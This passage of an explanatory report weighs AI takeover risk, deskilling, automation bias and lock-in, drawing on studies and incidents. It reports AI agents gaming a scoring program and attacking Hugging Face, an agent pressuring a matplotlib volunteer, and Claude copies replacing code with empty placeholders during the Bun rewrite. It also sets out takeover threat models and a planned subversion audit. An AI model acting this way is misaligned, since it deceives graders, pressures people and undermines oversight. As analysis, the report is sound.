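Models are also good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known security flaws in Anthropic's test. Their ability to stay hidden is harder to assess, because the most successful cases would go undetected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were conspicuous, and their heavy activity had already put one of OpenAI's services out of action in early July. But they had little reason to be careful, since they were mostly trying to deceive a scoring program.

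Robots lag well behind. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, can control robots in tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In an Anthropic demonstration quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the robots solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Fable 5.2 also outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots on a simulated two-armed machine. These results are impressive for a general model, but replacing a transformer at a substation is much harder than opening a bottle. According to Alexander's *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (2026), Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, had only reached early production by November.

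Even excellent robots would take time to spread. In *Bitid liiguvad kiiresti, aatomid märksa aeglasemalt*, an opinion article for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, Vaske points out that a company can copy software for almost nothing, but every excavator or robot arm needs steel, copper, chips, energy, transport and maintenance. Vaske adds that the economy could change drastically without a robot that can do everything, if automated mines supplied automated factories that made parts for more robots. The less human work such a chain needed, the faster it could grow, until it ran short of energy, land or ore.

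### Machines that need people

Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred AI, stresses this physical dependence, as Vinanzi does, and thinks it makes a war against humanity unlikely. In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, published in September 2026, he writes that AI needs electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks and technicians. In most scenarios, the machine stops if people cut the power or the network. A truly intelligent system would also understand that destroying the industry it depends on would be self-defeating.

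This is a strong argument against the claim that a machine will kill everyone soon. It is much weaker against the claim that a machine will govern, because a ruler can depend completely on its subjects, as kings did for food. Vaske mentions Varlam Shalamov's accounts of the Soviet labour camps, in which criminal bosses had other prisoners perform even trivial services for them. Vaske's point is that people use human labour where it is cheaper than a machine, but an AI system short of robots might use human labour for the same reason.

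The machine would have to make people work for it by paying them, deceiving them, threatening them or giving orders through an authority they already obey. Rogoyski considers influence over people and institutions the most likely way for advanced AI to exert control. The examples so far are small. The matplotlib agent tried to pressure one volunteer. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the others to veto the idea, and another rejected it.

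A machine government that depended on people would still be fragile. If it needed ten thousand engineers to keep its data centres running, many of them might strike, and some might sabotage the equipment. If robots could do most of the work and it needed only a hundred engineers, it could pay them extravagantly or watch each of them all day. Progress in robotics could therefore make such a government more secure long before robots can do everything.

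Rogoyski's power switch also protects people only if they can do without the machine, and the imaginary water company could not.

### What would raise or lower the odds

The next evidence may come from inside OpenAI. In November it agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, work there for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will check:

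- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

If the third claim were false and models had attempted subversion in ordinary work, that should raise the estimated probability of takeover more than any number of staged blackmails would. The reason for the attempt would also matter. An agent that hides a shortcut to finish its task is cheating, much as the agents in July did. It would be far more alarming if agents kept secret access after their task was over, passed it on to newer models, or tried to weaken the monitoring, because that would be evidence of an aim that lasts beyond a single task.

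Success on all four claims should lower the probability, but how much depends on what Apollo can see and publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. The result would be more convincing if misconduct also stayed rare in tests that models could not distinguish from real work, and if agents given impossible tasks began to stop and report the problem. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop and report in such cases.

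Changes in AI systems' abilities could change the odds of a takeover even if the systems behaved as they do now. METR's next assessment, tentatively planned for late 2026, could show whether agents can keep a rogue deployment running while people search hard for it. Machines' physical independence from people should be easier to observe. Rogoyski's objection would be much weaker if a power station and the factory that makes its spare parts ran for a year without human staff.

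## Whether people lose skills and stop checking

People can take over from a failed machine only if they can still do its work, and they will notice the failure only if they check its output. Deskilling is losing an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1983, Bainbridge expected both to occur in industrial plants. Most studies of them in AI users date from 2023 or later, and few followed anyone for longer than three months.

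### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool was switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6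 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues still found a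 fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come or how long the doctors had spent looking.

The examinations with AI in the same months fit either explanation. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the tool arrived. If the doctors had become worse, the AI made up about half of the loss. AI usually raises detection by about a fifth, according to a meta-analysis of 28 trials cited in the review *Colorectal Cancer*. So if the doctors were as good as ever and the new patients had fewer adenomas, AI should have raised the rate from 22.4 to about 27 per cent. With only 734 examinations, the observed rate could easily be 25.3 per cent by chance.

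The fall was also so fast that lost ability is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations unassisted, so they had not stopped practising. Attention could change faster than ability. A doctor used to having a machine point things out may look less carefully when it is off. Patients would suffer either way, but a hospital could probably correct a lapse of attention much sooner than it could rebuild a lost skill.

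Two other colonoscopy studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a study in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without the AI improved among doctors who started with a rate of 25 per cent or more and stayed about the same among the rest. The research team included developers of the AI, and none of the doctors was a beginner. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), tracked doctors forward in time instead of looking back through records. It found neither improvement nor loss, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026). One confounded study shows a fall and two show none, so it is too early to conclude that AI deskills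 experienced doctors.

### What pilots kept

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they offer longer-term evidence. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

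The sample was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so the study can't show how much of the trouble automation caused. If the pattern is general, though, it would make human supervision less reliable. At the imaginary water company, a retired operator called back in an emergency could probably still turn a valve, but might not notice that a chlorine sensor was giving false readings.

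### Learning with the answer available

People who use AI from the start of their training may never learn the skill. Bainbridge reported the same concern about later generations of plant operators.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 per cent of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check a machine's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

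Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells programming assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the quiz came shortly after the tasks and so can't show whether the gap would last. The assistant in the study only answered questions, whereas agents now write whole programs with little prompting. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents.

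Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a drop even in a skill people already had. Adults practised on 12 fraction problems, some with help from an AI that had the answers, and then everyone did three more alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for those who had not. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from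 the group without AI, while equally weak participants in the AI group stayed in because the AI had solved the problems for them.

Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment, with 585 participants, by testing everyone's skill beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 against 77 per cent). The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was not statistically significant. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and the researchers removed the AI without warning, so some people may have been annoyed rather than less able. The gap also appeared after only a quarter of an hour, and it could disappear as quickly.

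Trials have found both gains and losses in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial of 211 students in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61 per cent of the group. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, with 120 students, those who studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test after 45 days.

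The design of the tool may explain part of this disagreement. In a trial with about a thousand secondary-school pupils, which Fan also describes, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 17 per cent worse in a later exam than those without AI. Pupils whose GPT-4 tutor was instructed to give hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. So AI need not harm learning, but people left to themselves may not choose a version that protects their learning. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the AI.

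Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. Companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what the users can do alone, and the researchers who test people alone have at most about a thousand participants.

### When the machine is wrong

Experts can fail to use their skills even when they haven't lost them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made it up. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

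| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so some of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping people rather than wrong ones misleading them. Real systems also make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The figures show that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not how often it happens in a hospital.

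A low error rate would not remove the danger. If a system were wrong about one image in a hundred, an inexperienced radiologist with the scores in the table would be right 79.1 per cent of the time. That is 0.6 percentage points less than with perfect advice, and a hospital that tracked averages would hardly notice the difference. If a faulty update then made the system wrong about every image, the same radiologist would get one in five right.

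In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Experience protected readers completely in this experiment and partly in the mammography experiment.

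A machine can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers, working without AI, found 71 per cent of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark. When they used the AI, they found 39 per cent of them. The researchers had chosen examinations with many AI errors, so this result too overstates the everyday risk.

Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped at all. Another experiment Sánchez cites found that wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so automation bias may largely be ordinary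 trust in advice.

### When the machine helps

Patients often do better when doctors use AI, despite its mistakes. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so doctors detected more cancers without missing more. If automation bias occurred, it did not cancel out the benefit.

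However, the Swedish trial tested doctors while their AI was working, and over-dependence concerns what happens when it stops. The trial also found that AI cut the work of reading the scans by 44 per cent. This is a saving for the hospitals, but radiologists also kept in practice by reading scans, and a new radiologist would see far fewer than an older colleague had.

Doctors don't always accept what AI tells them. In a trial with 50 physicians working through difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little, but doctors who simply copied the model's answers would presumably have scored closer to 92. People can trust a machine too much in one task and too little in another, and both mistakes do harm because people can't tell when the machine is right.

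### The Chinese ship

Vinanzi's example of misplaced trust is the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*, an analyst in the US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false claim that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

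The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes what followed. The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. They launched aircraft and had boarding teams prepare. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that AI had produced its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

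The analyst was best placed to catch the error, with access to both the chatbot's answer and the intelligence behind it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the false identification to the analyst, while other outlets attribute it to the chatbot. In either case, the analyst vouched for it. The commanders had less information, and once AI had put the answer into the usual format, they had no obvious reason to treat it differently from a report by someone who had read the manifest. The US government also had no common standard for verifying what its AI tools produce.

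The officials who stopped the boarding still had the skill to check the claim and the authority to act on what they found. But they looked closely only after the planes had taken off, and it is unclear whether a less dramatic operation would have received the same attention. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

Analysts made this kind of mistake before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. One case involving AI also can't show whether AI makes such errors more frequent. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not establish which AI tool the analyst had used or what the ship in that case was carrying. AI plausibly made the process faster, since one person could turn raw intelligence into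 a finished report without a colleague reading the sources.

### Ordinary conversations

Most people who rely on AI don't use it to read scans or plan military operations. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using an automated, privacy-protecting tool. It describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

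For example, a resident might use a chatbot while deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot could wrongly convince the resident that the forest is worthless scrub. It could press the resident to rank jobs above nature, against their own convictions. The resident could also submit a public comment they asked the chatbot to write, without noticing that it expresses someone else's opinion.

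A single conversation rarely shows what the user did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a personal crisis. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users had the chatbot write romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and apparently sent them word for word. Others regretted sending such messages because the wording did not sound like their own.

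If the true rate were one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases daily. But these would mostly be separate personal troubles, far short of a society being unable to run its hospitals.

The study is also only indirect evidence of deskilling. The researchers point out that someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without being disempowered. People can also be disempowered without losing a skill, like the resident in the example, who could still write a good comment without help. The researchers looked at conversations one at a time, so they could not see whether anyone became more reliant over the months.

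Two of their findings do suggest the problem could grow. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who was leaving ratings could explain this. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which partly supports the assumption in Oberman's advice model that building dependence wins approval. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings might encourage dependence without meaning to.

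### How to find out whether the loss lasts

A skill that has faded may come back quickly. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s that relearning a forgotten list takes less time than learning it the first time. The same may be true of reading scans or flying by hand, in which case a few weeks of practice would restore most of what experts had lost. The Polish study can't show whether this happens, because it ended while the doctors were still using AI.

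Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. To find out whether a loss of skill lasts, researchers would have to add a recovery period. They could randomly assign experienced doctors to a year with or without AI and test everyone unaided at the start and the end. Both groups would then work without AI and be tested again after one, three and six months. The tests could use recorded examinations, so that no patient would be worse off. If the gap between the groups closed within a month, the cause would probably be habit or inattention, and regular practice days would be an adequate fallback. A gap that remained after six months of unaided work would be the strongest evidence so far for the fear of over-dependence.

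Such a trial would have to be large. Each group would need about 820 examinations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 3,400 per group, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to be similar.

Studying learners requires a different design, and Fan has outlined one. Researchers would link consenting students' AI conversations to tests the students take without AI, some immediately, some after a delay and some on unfamiliar problems. They would also run an experiment that randomly varies whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback on the student's own attempt. Fan expects effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so the study would need thousands of students. Fan also wants to follow them across several courses to see whether early losses fade or build up. Learners have no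 earlier skill to recover, so researchers would have to keep testing them until they reached the level people used to reach without AI, or clearly stopped short of it.

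## Whether automated systems can still be understood and replaced

Doctors and pilots who have kept their skills can still be helpless if nobody can restart or replace the machines they work with. Lock-in should become visible when a widely used system stops without warning, or when an organisation tries to leave a supplier it relies on. Both have happened on a large scale since 2024.

### Four outages

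The figures below come mostly from the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

| Outage | Reach | Time to recovery | What people did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 97 per cent back within a week | Kept paper records, wrote boarding passes by hand |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models | Over 4 hours | Waited or used a rival |
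| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | Thousands of companies, including Snapchat and the payment service Venmo | About 15 hours | Mostly waited; some had copies running in other regions |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Part of a network that serves about a fifth of all websites | About 6 hours, with most traffic back after 3 | Mostly waited |

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers an update that made its program look for a 21st value in a list of 20. The program runs in the innermost part of Windows, so the whole computer crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to start them by hand and delete the faulty file. Assuming 15 minutes per machine, repairing them all would take about 2 million hours. The repairs went fairly quickly because thousands of organisations had technicians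 who could follow a short set of instructions. Delta Air Lines took days longer than its rivals to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights, because its program for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes.

Amazon's failure began with two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses. One copy, running late, put an outdated record into use, and the other deleted it because it was outdated, which left a central database with no address. The program could not correct itself, so engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours. By then the backlog had overwhelmed the system that starts new servers, and Amazon later wrote that it had no established procedure for recovering from this.

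A new monitoring program at OpenAI overloaded the software that manages the company's servers, and engineers needed that same software to remove the program. At Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, a file used to recognise bots grew too large for the company's software to handle. The resulting outage made ChatGPT and its rival Claude unreachable for many people, although neither company's models had failed. Keeping one chatbot as a fallback for the other did not help these users, because both depended on Cloudflare.

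These cases support Perrow's point about tightly coupled systems, but they are poor evidence that dependence on automated systems is irreversible. Engineers found each cause within hours and then restored the system to an earlier state. In most of the cases, the main fallback was waiting, which only works for short outages. A pensions office, for example, could pay people a day late but not three months late.

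Engineers can read ordinary software line by line, but an AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Its makers may therefore have to withdraw a faulty version before they can explain the fault. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. It restored the previous version within days and published its explanation afterwards. Restoring an earlier version works only if that version still exists and still suits the job.

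### The Pentagon changes supplier

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tested what happens when a user wants to stop using an AI system. Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools the US government used for classified work. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using its products.

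More than three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products about five weeks after the deadline, so the six-month plan overran by roughly a fifth.

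Accounts conflict on the hardest part, which was replacing Claude in Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, operated by Palantir. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but he had an obvious interest in describing a smooth change. The BBC's sources, cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that staff had used it for intelligence and for operations against Iran until the week before the announcement. Those sources were mostly anonymous, but Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, agreed on the record that such tools are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

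Hegseth considered the company a danger to national security but still allowed the armed forces to use Claude for six more months, which suggests that he did not think they could manage without it any sooner. Dependence slowed the change, but a very large bureaucracy still replaced a deeply embedded AI model during a war.

The department could make the change because close substitutes were available. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and that the department now wanted several. He also said that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Nobody has published a comparison of the department's intelligence work before and after the change, so its effect on quality is unknown.

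MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with Anthropic in August over wider federal restrictions, while a Washington appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one in September. Neither ruling changes what the case shows about lock-in.

The Pentagon left one AI company but did not reduce its use of AI. Vincent quotes an official who now refuses to look at his team's work unless they have run it through AI at least once. If a fault or an attack disabled all the suppliers together, the experience of swapping Claude for ChatGPT would help little.

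### Chinese models in American companies

American companies face a similar question about Chinese open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the models, adapt them and run them on their own computers. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of a select committee on China warned that the United States was becoming dependent on these models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they warned removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

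In their foreword, the chairmen base that timescale on telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually paid for a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen write that replacing AI models "can take months of work", which is close to what the Pentagon needed. However, they consider models harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy without knowing what is inside. Finding the models might therefore take much of the time, and the committees recommend, among other things, a list of the AI components in each product.

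Open-weight models are widely used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of the text that OpenRouter's American users sent. This figure may overstate their use, because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually keen on cheap models, but it also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

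Companies keep using Chinese models mainly because of the price. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text, so a company that spends $100,000 a year on a Chinese model through an online service might have to pay as much as $3 million. That could ruin a small company, but a larger one could afford it. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that Cursor, a coding tool built partly on a Chinese model, told the committees it was considering moving away from such models because of geopolitical risk. Its owner, SpaceX, develops its own model, which most companies cannot do.

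Open weights also protect users in a way that Anthropic's or OpenAI's services do not, because the developer cannot withdraw the file once a company has it. The chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the copies on American servers would keep working, although they would fall further behind newer models each month.

Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks vague and thinks the bigger danger is that American developers will be unable to compete. If cheap Chinese models drove every comparable product off the market, companies would be locked in, with no alternative at any price. The committees want the United States to build its own open models, which would keep a substitute available.

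### Half a million lines in eleven days

The strongest evidence against lock-in is an AI's rewrite of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and he was tired of the resulting crashes. Rust, another language, prevents many such mistakes automatically, but Bun had grown to 535,496 lines, and a rewrite would have meant a year without improvements. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude completed the rewrite in 11 days.

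Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, and two others were given the result without the reasoning behind it and told to assume it was wrong and look for the error. The first attempt to fit the pieces together produced about 16,000 error messages. When Sumner asked the copies to remove them, some replaced the troublesome parts with empty placeholders, so he changed their instructions. He accepted the new version only when it passed all of Bun's existing automatic tests, which contained more than a million checks.

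The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. He is not a neutral judge, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but the result is public. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found convincing signs that it was already running on the new version.

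The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why speed matters. During a long rewrite, other programmers keep adding features to the old version, and the new one has to catch up, so a project planned for nine months can take more than two years. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old program to change. If replacing the unpopular operating systems that Weizenbaum described had cost as little as Bun's rewrite, their owners might well have done it.

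Bun was an unusually easy case, though. Its creator was still there, and its tests were thorough. They were also written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new. A benefits program from the 1980s may have no living author and few tests. AI could still translate it, but nobody could tell whether an odd result was a translation error, a mistake in the original program, or a deliberate rule.

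### Who understands the new code

Sumner says that anyone who understood the Zig version understands the Rust one, because Claude translated it almost line for line. He compared a good deal of the code himself. But the change added just over a million lines, which would take a person reading 400 lines an hour about 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Most of his confidence comes from the tests and from having checked that the reviewing copies of Claude caught errors.

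His own list of mistakes weakens his answer. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary instruction was inside a safety check. Zig ran it every time, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program, so the instruction disappeared with the check. A programmer who knew the old version perfectly could have read that line and thought it was fine.

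The rewrite also made some things clearer. To translate the program, Claude had to work out which part of it was responsible for each piece of memory, and it recorded the answers in a table the team can consult. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, now enforces many rules that programmers used to have to remember.

The team no longer relies on the old code, but it now relies on the AI that replaced that code. An automatic tester searches parts of Bun for faults day and night and sends them to Claude, which proposes corrections for people to review. Since Claude Code runs on Bun, a serious fault in Bun could disable the tool the team would normally use to fix it, much as OpenAI's engineers lost the software they needed in December 2024. The team could go back to an older version. Its current members could probably also manage without AI because they knew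 Bun before the rewrite, but programmers who join in five years will have learned it with Claude's help.

### Understanding as a goal

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, think this problem extends to AI as a whole. In a 2026 *Science* editorial, they argued that people are running out of time to make sense of AI. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* lists their reasons, including that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that AI understands people better and better while people understand it less. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their warning that, without sustained effort, people may come to depend on systems they don't understand. The editorial is a warning from two experts, and no measurement yet shows how fast understanding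 is shrinking.

In mathematics the loss is easier to see, because a computer can check a proof line by line whether or not anyone understands it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, one medallist, Peter Scholze, had made a similar point in June when he welcomed the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles for AI in mathematics.

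The medallists complain that mathematics loses its purpose, not that it becomes dangerous. An engineer can safely rely on a theorem that nobody understands if a computer has checked the proof. But no program can check in the same way whether a patient needed an operation or a family deserved a benefit. Losing the ability to follow such decisions is more serious because human judgement is often the only check on them.

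Some automated systems seem poorly understood because companies keep their workings secret. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in the Netherlands, told Scientific American that companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a journal until more than a year later, though people at the company already knew how the system worked. Governments could require companies to publish such details, but that would not help with a system its own makers cannot explain.

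### Switch-off drills

A planned drill could show what would happen if an organisation had to work without AI for months, which outages and changes of supplier do not. The organisation would switch a system off for a day, later for a week, and then for a month in one district, without help from the supplier. It would record how much work staff completed, how many mistakes they made and how long they took to get a substitute running. It would repeat the drill every year.

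Suppose a benefits office uses AI to handle 100 claims a day, 30 of them urgent, and staff deal with the urgent ones first. In drills without the AI, staff manage 60 claims a day in the first year but only 20 in the fifth. A one-day outage would seem minor in either year. But an outage of five working days would leave 200 claims waiting in the first year, none of them urgent, and 400 in the fifth, including 50 urgent claims from people who may have no money for food. The drills would reveal the decline years before an outage did.

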